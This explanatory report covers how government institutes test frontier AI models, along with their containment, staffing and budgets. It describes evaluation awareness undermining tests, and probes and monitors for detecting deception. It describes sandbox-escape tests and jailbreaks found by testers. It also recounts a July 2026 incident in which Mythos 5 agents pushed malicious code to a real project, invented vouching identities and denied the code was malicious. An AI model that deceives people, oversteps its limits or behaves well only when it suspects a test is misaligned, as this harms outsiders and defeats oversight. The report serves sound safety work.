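Suppose a model always behaves well when it considers that it may be in an alignment evaluation, and testers see no misconduct in 100 scenarios. If the model considered the possibility in two of them, the other 98 are informative, and the testers can be 95% confident that its rate of misconduct when unsuspecting is below about 3%. If it considered the possibility in 90, only ten are informative, and the testers can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 26%.

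That is the worst case. A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, and it may behave the same whether or not it suspects a test, as Anthropic asks Claude to do. But testers can't tell from a clean result alone whether the model is well behaved or behaved well because it suspected a test. They also can't just discard the runs in which the model was suspicious, because the ten that remain may be the mildest scenarios.

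Claude models released after Mythos 5 hardly ever attacked in UK AISI's scenarios, but Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the models had become better behaved or better at recognising the test. Anthropic had published a parallel analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

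cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, makes a similar complaint about the company's own tests. Anthropic reported that in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, signs of test awareness inside the model were connected to a definite choice it made. For three earlier models the figures were between 32% and 36%. It offered little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The criticism is fair, since a reader needs that estimate to know how far to discount a good result.

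A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave more carefully, but one that thinks its targets are simulated may attack them more readily, as Mythos 5 apparently did in July. UK AISI therefore counts the two suspicions separately. It also recommends that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model has described the setting as a simulation, because some models do the same in real use.

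In June, Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that test awareness in Chinese models had risen from almost nothing to near American levels within a few months.

An institute that reports finding no deception should therefore also publish how often the model's output mentioned that it might be in a test, and the results from matched pairs. OpenAI took a step in this direction when it revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), six days after publication, to state that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

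### Role-play, contrived scenarios and the word "intends"

A sceptic can explain many of these results without assuming that the model is deceptive. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about AI systems that turn on their makers, so a model that reads about its own replacement may simply be continuing a familiar story. The continuation test is especially open to this objection because the testers wrote the beginning of the story.

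The scenarios can also be contrived. In some of the 2025 tests, UK AISI instructed the model running the scenario to convince the tested model that the task was against its interests and get it to "sneakily sabotage the task". The model running the scenario sometimes responded by rewriting harmless tasks. For example, it changed a task about improving a model's mathematics into one about solving pupils' homework for them instead of teaching them. UK AISI noticed the problem and also ran a gentler version.

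Words such as "intends" and "deceives" suggest a human mind with settled aims, and nobody has shown that these models have one. Readers can also mistake an ability for an inclination. For instance, OpenAI's evidence that Astra could escape monitoring comes largely from tests in which the company told the model to try. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports Anthropic's view that Mythos is not scheming, but pursues its user's goal too hard and treats the limits in its way as flexible.

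The July incident is a good answer to the role-play objection. Mythos 5 may well have been role-playing in an exercise, but the people it attacked were real. A government that wants to protect them needs to know how often a model does this, whatever the model's internal reasoning. The replay also started from the record of a real test rather than an invented story, so it is less contrived than the sabotage scenarios.

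The sceptics are largely right about language, but the main findings don't depend on it. "Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs" contains no claim about a mind. "Motivated reasoning" does imply one, and Järviniemi and colleagues admit that the motive is difficult to analyse. Institutes should report what the model did, how often, and what it did in a comparison condition, because a single alarming transcript with no comparison deserves little weight. They should keep their interpretation separate from these results.

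If a model is merely over-eager, clearer limits and better training may fix the problem, and its reasoning is still a useful guide to what it is doing. If it is hiding a goal of its own, nothing it writes is reliable. The public evidence fits over-eagerness better. But tests for hidden goals are the ones most weakened when a model knows it is being tested, so the lack of evidence for such goals is less reassuring than it seems.

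### Why testers want to see inside

A model may write differently when it is being tested. Its internal activations offer partly separate evidence. Testers record them while the model processes honest and dishonest examples, then train a probe to tell the two apart. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and flags possible deception if the total passes a threshold.

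Anthropic's work suggests that a model's activations can reveal that it suspects a test when its text does not. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of one of the company's system cards, reports that activations pointed to such suspicion in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests of Mythos Preview. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 did not always say when it was aware of being tested. Even so, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

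An outside tester can't repeat these measurements with text-only access to the model. Probes require the white-box access described earlier, which developers seldom give. An institute with that access could also weaken the internal signal associated with test awareness, rerun the scenario and see whether the model behaved worse. That experiment would address the question cheema complains Anthropic left open.

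Testers need to use probes carefully. In the auditing game, probes gave better evidence than transcripts, but they also flagged honest models as deceptive, and the blue team found their results hard to interpret and trust. Testers can train a probe only on examples of deception they have already found or made, and any deception that a frontier model develops on its own may be represented differently inside the model.

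Access to a model's full written reasoning is easier to arrange, and UK AISI had it for every model in the October study. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) calls on developers to report five indicators of how well people can monitor a model's reasoning, including third-party access to that reasoning. Because current disclosures rest largely on developers' own evaluations, the paper also recommends repeating an audit across several developers with deeper access. But written reasoning is becoming a less dependable substitute for examining a model's internals. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected.

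## Keeping a dangerous test contained

To find out what a model could do if misused, testers have to create some of the danger themselves. They switch off its filters, give it tools and a large computing budget, and set it a task such as breaking into a network. If the model then acts outside the test, it does so without the public version's protections.

The paperwork is hazardous too, especially the transcripts, since a helpful-only model may have answered weapons questions correctly and at length.

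Testers also have access to unreleased models, which hostile states want. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, list seven security risks of giving outsiders access, including theft of the model, stolen login details and accounts that stay open after the tests end. They name state-backed groups among the likely attackers for every risk except accidental exposure. Their paper, which Google supported, covers private evaluators and includes some threats that are still hypothetical, but a government institute that tests several developers' models is probably at least as attractive a target. In an earlier case of outside access, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the full model then appeared on a public file-sharing network.

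The harm from a breach depends on how much access the testers had. If a thief steals a tester's login, the developer can end the thief's access to the model by closing the account, but it has no way to do so once the thief has the weights.

### Walls and network limits

A sandbox is usually either a container, which shares the core of the host computer's operating system, or a virtual machine, which runs its own. A program has to get through more layers to escape from a virtual machine. In March 2026 UK AISI released SandboxEscapeBench, a test of whether agents can break out of containers. AISI found that frontier models reliably exploited common configuration faults, such as giving the sandboxed program too many privileges. Larger token budgets significantly raised their success rate, so the long runs that evaluators need to measure capability fairly also make an escape more likely.

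An agent can learn a lot about its testers without escaping its sandbox. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* (April 2026) describes an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on the institute's research platform. Despite some countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who its operator was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model that detects it is on a testing institute's computers can infer that it is probably being tested, which weakens any test of its propensities. If it also has an outgoing connection, it could reveal staff names or details of secret projects.

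In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance for organisations that train or test advanced agents. The agencies advise testers to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses in the testers' controls. Testers should give an agent access only to what its task requires and, where possible, use fresh infrastructure for each run and discard it afterwards. They should block all network traffic except to a short list of approved addresses, and send the permitted traffic through a gateway that they monitor.

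The agencies also recommend telling the agent exactly what it may and may not do. This is sensible and takes little effort, but is a weak barrier. *Securing AI testing environments*, which the Australian government published in November 2026, cautions against relying solely on prompts or a model's own safeguards. It recommends login credentials that expire quickly and that staff can revoke.

### Watching a run and stopping it

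Testers need a live monitor to prevent an attack, because staff can only use records afterwards to explain it. The monitor is software, often a second language model, that checks an agent's actions as they happen and flags or blocks those outside the task. The American agencies also want testers to check that the monitor works and protect it from interference, because a clever agent may try to avoid it.

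Someone must also be able to stop the run at any hour. The Australian guidance tells organisations to test their emergency shutdown procedures and make sure operators can isolate the affected systems. But switching off an agent, however quickly, doesn't recall an email it has sent or close an account it has opened.

### Secret questions and classified rooms

Answers and marking software should be outside the sandbox so that the agent can't read them. Few people inside the institute need to see a complete set of weapons questions. Transcripts of dangerous answers need the same protection as the questions. Keeping the questions from the developer requires something like the secure enclave described earlier.

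For the most sensitive tests, a government can use staff with security clearances and classified computers. But testers can't send classified questions to an ordinary commercial server, so the developer has to make the model available on a secure system, as Anthropic did for the American nuclear tests.

An agent on a classified network cut off from the internet has very little chance of harming outsiders. However, moving each new model and tool onto the network takes time, which testers rarely have before a release, and people without clearance can't check the results.

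### The July 2026 incident

UK AISI had only some of these layers in place when it compared a new cyber range with an existing one in July 2026. It ran seven models 122 times in total, inside virtual machines that separated them from its other systems. It gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it switched off the developers' cyber filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July.

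Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs. Nine in 43 is 21%, but this is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do the same elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

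One Mythos 5 agent carried out most of the actions in a single sustained effort. It tried to get malicious code into a public software project that it seems to have wrongly connected with its task. It invented people to vouch for the code and sent messages to the project's maintainers. When a member of the public warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and used a second false identity to support the denial. The institute's technical report, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) described in a blog post, includes a timeline covering 34.5 hours.

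A human maintainer refused the code. A suspicious outsider ran it, but in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it admitted that in several cases people's vigilance only narrowly prevented it.

On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within about an hour of the alert they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. The response was fast but came three days after the first unsanctioned actions. The alert came from general security monitoring because the test had no monitoring of its own, and an agent that had not used Tor might have continued for longer.

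### Why the agents did it

AISI concluded that the agents were trying to complete the task. Some of the instructions were misconfigured, so in several runs the agent wrongly believed that it could not succeed without going beyond the intended scope. This explains only part of the behaviour, because in other runs agents overstepped even though they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI had also not told the agents to avoid social engineering (deceiving people to gain access) or to limit their use of the internet. Until then, it was unclear whether models trained to behave well needed such instructions. A later replay of the case suggests that such instructions would have reduced the attacks but not reliably prevented them.

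None of the agents escaped from the sandbox or tried to. Willison was surprised that the institute had not restricted their network access and thought it entirely unsurprising that agents with open access and no filters had attacked real targets. His criticism is fair, because the sandbox protected the institute's other systems but did almost nothing to protect anyone outside. UK AISI says it already had fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. It had accepted the risk of open access with earlier, weaker models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

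UK AISI's incident is unlikely to have been a publicity stunt, because the institute sells no models and had to admit its own mistakes. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators wondered whether incidents of this kind were staged to show off developers' new tools. Developers have had similar failures. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that OpenAI tightened its safeguards after its models tried to break into Hugging Face.

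### What UK AISI changed

The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests. In August it promised tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs evaluations and their environments. Staff must now justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. The institute also said it was adding checks that tasks can be solved by the intended route, and auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed.

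On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that the institute had made the three promised changes, with help from the NCSC, and could resume most of its testing. It described these changes as the first phase of the work. They address the most direct causes of the incident. The network controls are the most important change because they work even if the agent ignores its instructions and the monitor misses something. The pause lasted about two months, far longer than testers usually have with a model before its release.

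UK AISI also wanted METR to do an independent review, and in August the two were still working out the review's scope. Until then the main account of the incident had come from the institute itself, though it had published a 35-page technical report.

OpenAI responded by reviewing its arrangements with outside testers. According to Paubox's *AI safety institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization*, the review includes how the company assesses requests for internet access and what conditions should stop a test. OpenAI has good reason to care, since the agents were running its model. But a company could end up deciding how realistic a government's test of its product may be.

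### What containment costs

Each restriction can change the score, and some of the losses are avoidable.

| Restriction | Possible effect on the result | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No live internet | The model lacks tools and documents that an attacker would have | Keep local copies of them in the sandbox |
| Developer's filters left on | Refusals look like lack of ability | Switch the filters off and tighten the network limits |
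| Live blocking | False alarms end runs that would have succeeded | Block the single action and let the run continue |
| Strict rules of engagement | The model avoids methods that an attacker would use | Provide simulated people and websites that it may attack |
| Simulated internet | The model notices the simulation and behaves differently | Use it for capability tests, and measure test awareness in propensity tests |

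Live blocking can interrupt many harmless runs even when the monitor rarely makes mistakes. If a monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000, it will flag at least one action in about 39% of harmless 500-action runs (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, assuming independent errors). If each flag ended the run, the model would seem much less capable than it is.

A restriction may lower a model's score partly by preventing cheating, so a lower score is not always a loss. An institute can estimate the restriction's total effect by running harmless tasks with and without it and reading the transcripts where the results differ.

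The Zero Energy results suggest that good containment doesn't have to hide a very strong capability. GPT-6.2 Astra got a perfect score in November, after UK AISI had made the changes. But a perfect score can't reveal a small loss in capability, and a weaker model might have failed because of a missing tool.

Testers can reproduce most of what a hacker needs from the internet inside a cyber range. The main exception is other people, because a simulated software maintainer may be easier or harder to fool than a real one. A contained test will therefore give only a rough idea of how well a model deceives people. A government that needs a better measure can recruit volunteers as targets. Live internet access should be rare and limited to approved addresses, because the public never agreed to take part in a test.

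### Preparing for the next incident

The American guidance of October 2026 also covers what to do when containment fails. Its ten practices are grouped into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) called it the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on securing sandboxes for model tests.

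NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the explicit or implicit limits set by its operator. UK AISI had not told its agents what was forbidden online, but the July attacks would still count because the definition includes implicit limits. It excludes actions caused by a hostile outsider, for example by hiding instructions in a web page. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one, which could include an agent finding an unguarded route to the internet but not using it. Recording near-misses lets an institute repair a fault before anyone is hurt.

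The agencies say that before testing, organisations should agree how to recognise an incident and score its severity, and practise their response. Organisations should also give outsiders a way to report problems. This might not have helped in July, because the people the agent approached had little way of knowing that a British government test was responsible. After an incident, testers should preserve the evidence, stop the activity, and verify and strengthen containment before they resume. They should then coordinate with the people affected, notify the government and share information publicly.

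UK AISI did much of this before the guidance existed. It told GitHub, which hosted the software project, worked with the company to remove what the agent had left behind, and published its account about a week after the alert. But notifying the government means little when the tester is part of the government. A state institute should report to a separate body that can investigate it. In Britain, the NCSC would otherwise be a natural choice, but it helped to design the new controls.

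The guidance is voluntary and leaves severity scores for future work. It also covers agents that companies are still training. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which covers a May meeting of more than 400 people, lists clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users among the work still to do. A government tester doesn't fit neatly into any of those groups. In the July case, Anthropic and OpenAI had built the models, while UK AISI had chosen the task, opened the network and run the models without their filters. An access agreement should therefore settle in advance who watches the run, who can stop it, and who must warn and compensate anyone it harms.

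## The people, money and computing an evaluator needs

A public institute needs its own staff for the work that starts when a developer hands over a model. It can borrow many of the people who prepare the tests, because they can do that work months earlier.

Machine-learning engineers are the hardest to do without. They connect the model to the tests, build its scaffolding and find out why a run failed. The institute also needs its own security staff, who guard the models and secret test questions and can stop a run at night. Someone has to negotiate with developers over access, time and publication, and developers are more likely to trust a person they already know.

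Outside biologists, chemists and professional hackers can write test questions and build practice networks, as SecureBio and SpecterOps did for UK AISI. Statisticians can come from elsewhere in government, as when CAISI wrote its statistical report with another part of NIST. But each field needs at least one permanent specialist. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (New York Times, in The Star, 2026) describes four UK AISI experts using software that sent a chatbot thousands of prompts until it gave instructions for making anthrax. An engineer can build that software, but a biologist has to judge whether the instructions would work.

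### Competing with AI companies

Technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (2025). The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, a 2026 job advert, offers most recruits between £65,000 and £145,000. The top of that range is about $195,000, less than a fifth of what those companies' staff can earn.

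To pay even that much, the institute hires for this role outside the civil service's usual pay framework for digital specialists and adds a "technical allowance" to an ordinary salary. At the highest level, the salary is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. The institute pays a 28.97% pension contribution on the salary but not on the allowance.

Many of the staff gave up far better-paid jobs for what some call a government "tour of duty". If they see the job as temporary, the institute will have to keep replacing them, and anyone who expects to return to a company will have a reason not to offend it. A government also can't rely on recruits to make financial sacrifices as large as that of Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, who avoided a conflict of interest by selling his stake in Anthropic after he joined. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 it looked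 as though it could soon be worth $900 billion.

UK AISI also avoided some of the usual hiring rules. It can employ people of nearly any nationality in many technical roles, and in 2024 it announced an office in San Francisco to recruit there. Recruits need a criminal record check and basic clearance before they start, and some roles need higher clearance, which typically takes months. Foreign nationals may not qualify for the highest levels, so hiring them helps more with engineering than with classified weapons work.

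The EU AI Office had less freedom in hiring. In 2025 it advertised salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed. It could hire only EU citizens and was under pressure to balance their nationalities. Hiring took several months, and some candidates took other jobs while they waited. Applications for a lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the post was still empty the following autumn. By August 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as chief scientific adviser, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The public bodies also compete with each other for staff. The AI Office hired a researcher from UK AISI, and at least two of its own staff moved to UK AISI in 2025.

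Most of the growth in UK AISI's technical staff came in the first two years. When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the department that now contains AISI had one AI researcher. AISI's *Fourth progress report* counted more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024. The institute had about 90 technical staff in August 2025 and, according to AISI, more than 100 in 2026.

### Budgets and staff

| Body | Budget | Staff |
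|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £66m in 2025/26; £60m planned for 2026/27; a further £120m announced in October 2026 | About 250, of whom about 90 technical (August 2025); more than 100 technical (2026) |
| CAISSI | $10m a year (November 2026) | No figure; the Associated Press calls it "tiny" (November 2026) |
| EU AI Office | €46.5m for the whole office (2025) | More than 140, of whom more than 40 in the safety unit (June 2026) |
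| Canada's institute | C$50m over five years (November 2024) | No figure |
| Australia's institute | A$29.9m (December 2025) | No figure |

The Canadian and Australian figures are what those governments promised when they announced their institutes. The Star's article gives UK AISI "roughly 100 employees", which seems to count only the technical staff.

In October 2025, Britain's science department, DSIT (2025), published plans to give UK AISI £60 million a year until 2029/30 to "maintain current operations". That is 9% less than in 2025/26, before accounting for inflation. A year later, HM Treasury announced the additional £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), but gave no timetable. If the institute spent it evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28, its budget would rise to £100 million a year.

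*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, puts CAISSI's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's. That ratio matches the £60 million plan (about $80 million) and leaves out the new British money. The comparison is still slightly unfair to CAISSI, because UK AISI also funds outside research and CAISSI can call on other agencies.

The fiscal year 2026 spending agreement allowed CAISI "up to" $10 million, according to Federal Budget IQ, so the full amount isn't guaranteed. IFP, a Washington think tank, put the centre's funding that year at about $15 million, including a loan from a government modernisation fund. IFP estimated that even a limited version of the centre, running basic evaluations and writing baseline standards, would need $26 million a year.

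Politicians broadly agree that CAISSI needs more resources. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee unanimously approved a bill in June 2026 authorising $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032. An authorisation permits later spending but provides no money. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the proposal because nobody yet knew what the centre needed. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reported that the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, agreed that the centre would benefit from more resources.

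This support had not led to a larger appropriation by mid-November. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its fiscal year 2027 spending bill on 12 November. The committee Republicans' summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST but no separate amount for CAISSI. The House version would give NIST's research programmes $725 million, a cut of $119 million, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats. Neither bill was law by then, so $10 million remains the best current figure.

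Critics say the EU AI Office's safety unit is growing too slowly. The safety and compliance units had 71 people between them in August 2026, and the Commission expected to add about 40 posts in 2027, bringing the total to about 111. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Headcount is also a poor measure of testing capacity, because many of these people enforce the law and don't run evaluations. Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament that most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

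### Borrowing from the rest of government

The American centre makes up for some of its small budget by borrowing experts and equipment from other government agencies. It does this through the TRAINS taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which it set up in November 2024 and chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. They also develop tests and carry out red teaming together.

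For nuclear and some biological tests, borrowing staff and facilities from the laboratories is better than hiring. The laboratories already have secure buildings and scientists with security clearances, which CAISI could not reproduce even with ten times its budget. The centre also takes on guest researchers, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. The European Commission also draws on outside help, from the EU's cybersecurity agency and a panel of 60 independent scientists.

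But an evaluator that borrows experts can't control whether the organization lending them keeps them on staff. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* reported in August 2026 that the White House had as many as 30 people working on biological security at the end of the Biden administration. Former officials said that the team shrank rapidly under President Trump and that at times nobody there worked only on biosecurity. Those who filled in included a junior fellow without a security clearance and two CIA employees with little expertise in the field. A White House official said that the administration was strengthening biosecurity policy but did not address the staffing changes.

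Most of those 30 people coordinated agencies and advised senior officials, so their departure left fewer people who could explain to the president why a biology result mattered. It does not mean that TRAINS lost 30 testers. According to the same report, the administration also broke up parts of the Department of Homeland Security that dealt with biological threats. That is more direct evidence of a problem for the taskforce, because the department is a TRAINS member. CAISI, which has also lost staff and has no permanent director, would struggle to replace the lost knowledge of biological threats.

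Agencies that lend experts to CAISI have their own work, and a crisis that makes an AI test urgent may also keep those experts busy. CAISI therefore needs to employ at least one biologist, one chemist and one security specialist, and it needs agreements that specify how quickly other agencies will send people when a model arrives.

### Computing

A closed model normally runs on the developer's machines, so the institute needs less hardware to test it. The institute still has to provide the sandboxes, cyber ranges and storage, and pay for the models that mark answers and monitor runs. It needs many more high-end processors to run open-weight models itself, fine-tune them or study their activations. UK AISI has priority access to a public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion, which it shares with other researchers.

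Developers could let an institute use their models for free, but an institute that relied on this would have another reason to keep them happy. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. That may suit a laboratory that looks for biological threats, but a body that judges those companies' models should pay to use them, or at least have enough money to continue if the credits stop.

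### A rough estimate of the cost of testing one model

No institute has published the full cost of an evaluation. The estimate below combines published prices with assumptions, and the most important assumption is the number of staff.

Someone in the middle of UK AISI's pay scale earns about £110,000, or £128,000 with the pension contribution. With another 50% for managers, offices and employer's taxes, the cost is about £4,300 per person for each of 45 working weeks a year. An evaluation might need 20 people for six weeks, with four weeks spent working with the model and two on preparation and reporting.

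For computing, the estimate uses UK AISI's average of $10 for a long cyber run, and applies the same figure to autonomy tasks and deception scenarios. It uses $429 for each attempt at a cyber range, the higher of the two costs from Zero Energy, and assumes $1 for each answer to a science question. The tool-rebuilding costs come from ReproBAIT. The estimate then triples the computing total to allow for tuning prompts, broken runs and repeating tests on the final version of the model.

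| Area | People | Staff cost | Final runs | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | 5 | £129,000 | 560 questions, 5 times each; 18 attempts to rebuild biological tools | £7,000 |
| Cyber attack | 5 | £129,000 | 70 puzzles and 3 ranges, 10 times each | £45,000 |
| Autonomy | 3 | £77,000 | 228 tasks, 6 times each | £31,000 |
| Deception | 4 | £103,000 | 397 scenarios, 5 times each | £45,000 |
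| Shared engineering, statistics and security | 3 | £77,000 | None | None |
| Total | 20 | £515,000 | | £128,000 |

The total is about £640,000, four-fifths of it for staff. It would be about £390,000 with half as many people and about £1.2 million with twice as many. UK AISI's overall spending implies a similar total. Its 2025 budget was about £264,000 for each of its 250 employees, and at that rate 20 people for six weeks would cost about £700,000, including their share of the computing.

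The estimate leaves out trials with human participants and the work of building tests. Paying 153 people for the 156 hours each that the Active Site trial scheduled, at an assumed £15 an hour, would cost about £360,000 before laboratory costs. Ilott and Leung report in *Our First Year* that UK AISI spent "thousands of hours" building its first test suites.

UK AISI tested 16 models in that first year. At £640,000 each, those evaluations would cost about £10 million, or a sixth of a £60 million budget, which leaves money for new tests and research. CAISI's entire budget would pay for only 11 or 12. CAISI had nevertheless completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, so most of them were presumably narrower than the £640,000 evaluation or relied on other agencies' staff.

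### Must budgets grow as models improve?

UK AISI warned in July 2026 that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). More capable models can use more computing and need longer tasks to test them. If every run in the estimate cost ten times as much, one evaluation would cost about £1.8 million, and 16 would use nearly half of a £60 million budget. The cost of a run could plausibly rise that much within a year if it rises with the length of the task and tasks lengthen at the rate METR reports for time horizons.

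But the same work also gets cheaper. Breaking into Zero Energy typically cost less than half as much with GPT-6.2 Astra as with GPT-6 Astra. In misuse tests, evaluators also need to spend only as much as a plausible attacker would. If a criminal group could afford $10,000, a $10,000 test is a reasonable imitation, whether that buys one long run or a hundred short ones. Evaluators can't match the spending of hostile states, or of models working inside AI companies, because both can spend far more than any institute.

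Staff costs are harder to hold down. Tests become less useful as models improve, and each replacement takes longer to build because it has to be harder. AI can draft tasks and search transcripts, but people still have to check that the tasks measure the right thing, especially when the AI used comes from the developer whose model is being tested. Testing twice as many models also takes roughly twice the staff time.

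Budgets therefore probably have to grow, mainly to pay for people and new tests. Under Britain's original plan of £60 million a year until 2029/30, UK AISI would have had to test fewer models or test them less thoroughly. The extra £120 million should delay that choice. The money also needs to be flexible, because developers decide when the work arrives. DSIT can move some research funding from one financial year to another, which would let the institute save money in quiet periods for busier ones.

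## Who controls the testers, who sees the results and what they can trigger

An institute with enough staff and money can still produce results that nobody has to act on. So far, developers have decided how to respond to most government test results. In the summer of 2026, the US government also began to limit releases, without a published rule for when a model is too dangerous.

### From private advice to a government order

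Testers usually report a problem privately to the developer. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI's staff found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. They first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time, and could have let an attacker control the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, but the product was already public, so its users had been exposed until then.

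UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards led to fixes before release. It began in May 2025 and covered the protections for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, which came out that July and August. The institute's staff attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the staff attacked again, with meetings about once a week. The institute wrote more than a dozen detailed reports. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed its software, changed how it enforced its policies, or retrained its filters. By the end, finding an attack that beat the whole system took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker first. This account comes from OpenAI, which reports that UK AISI also thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

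Testers also need to check that developers' fixes work. In spring 2026 UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single method that bypasses a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. It worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking the final version, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. UK AISI had no power to hold the model back until it had completed that check.

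The US government went further with GPT-5.6. In June 2026 the White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy asked OpenAI to limit the launch to partners the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. About 20 companies got access on 26 June. CAISI did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The general release followed on 9 July.

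Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as a green light from the administration. A White House official rejected that, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted". The official may be legally right, since Executive Order 14409 rules out compulsory approval. But OpenAI had said it did not want a staggered release, and two weeks earlier it had seen what the government could do to a company's models.

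In that case, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. On 12 June it received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.

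The order followed from a finding by researchers at Amazon, not from a government evaluation. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 so that it identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tried, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic says CAISSI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

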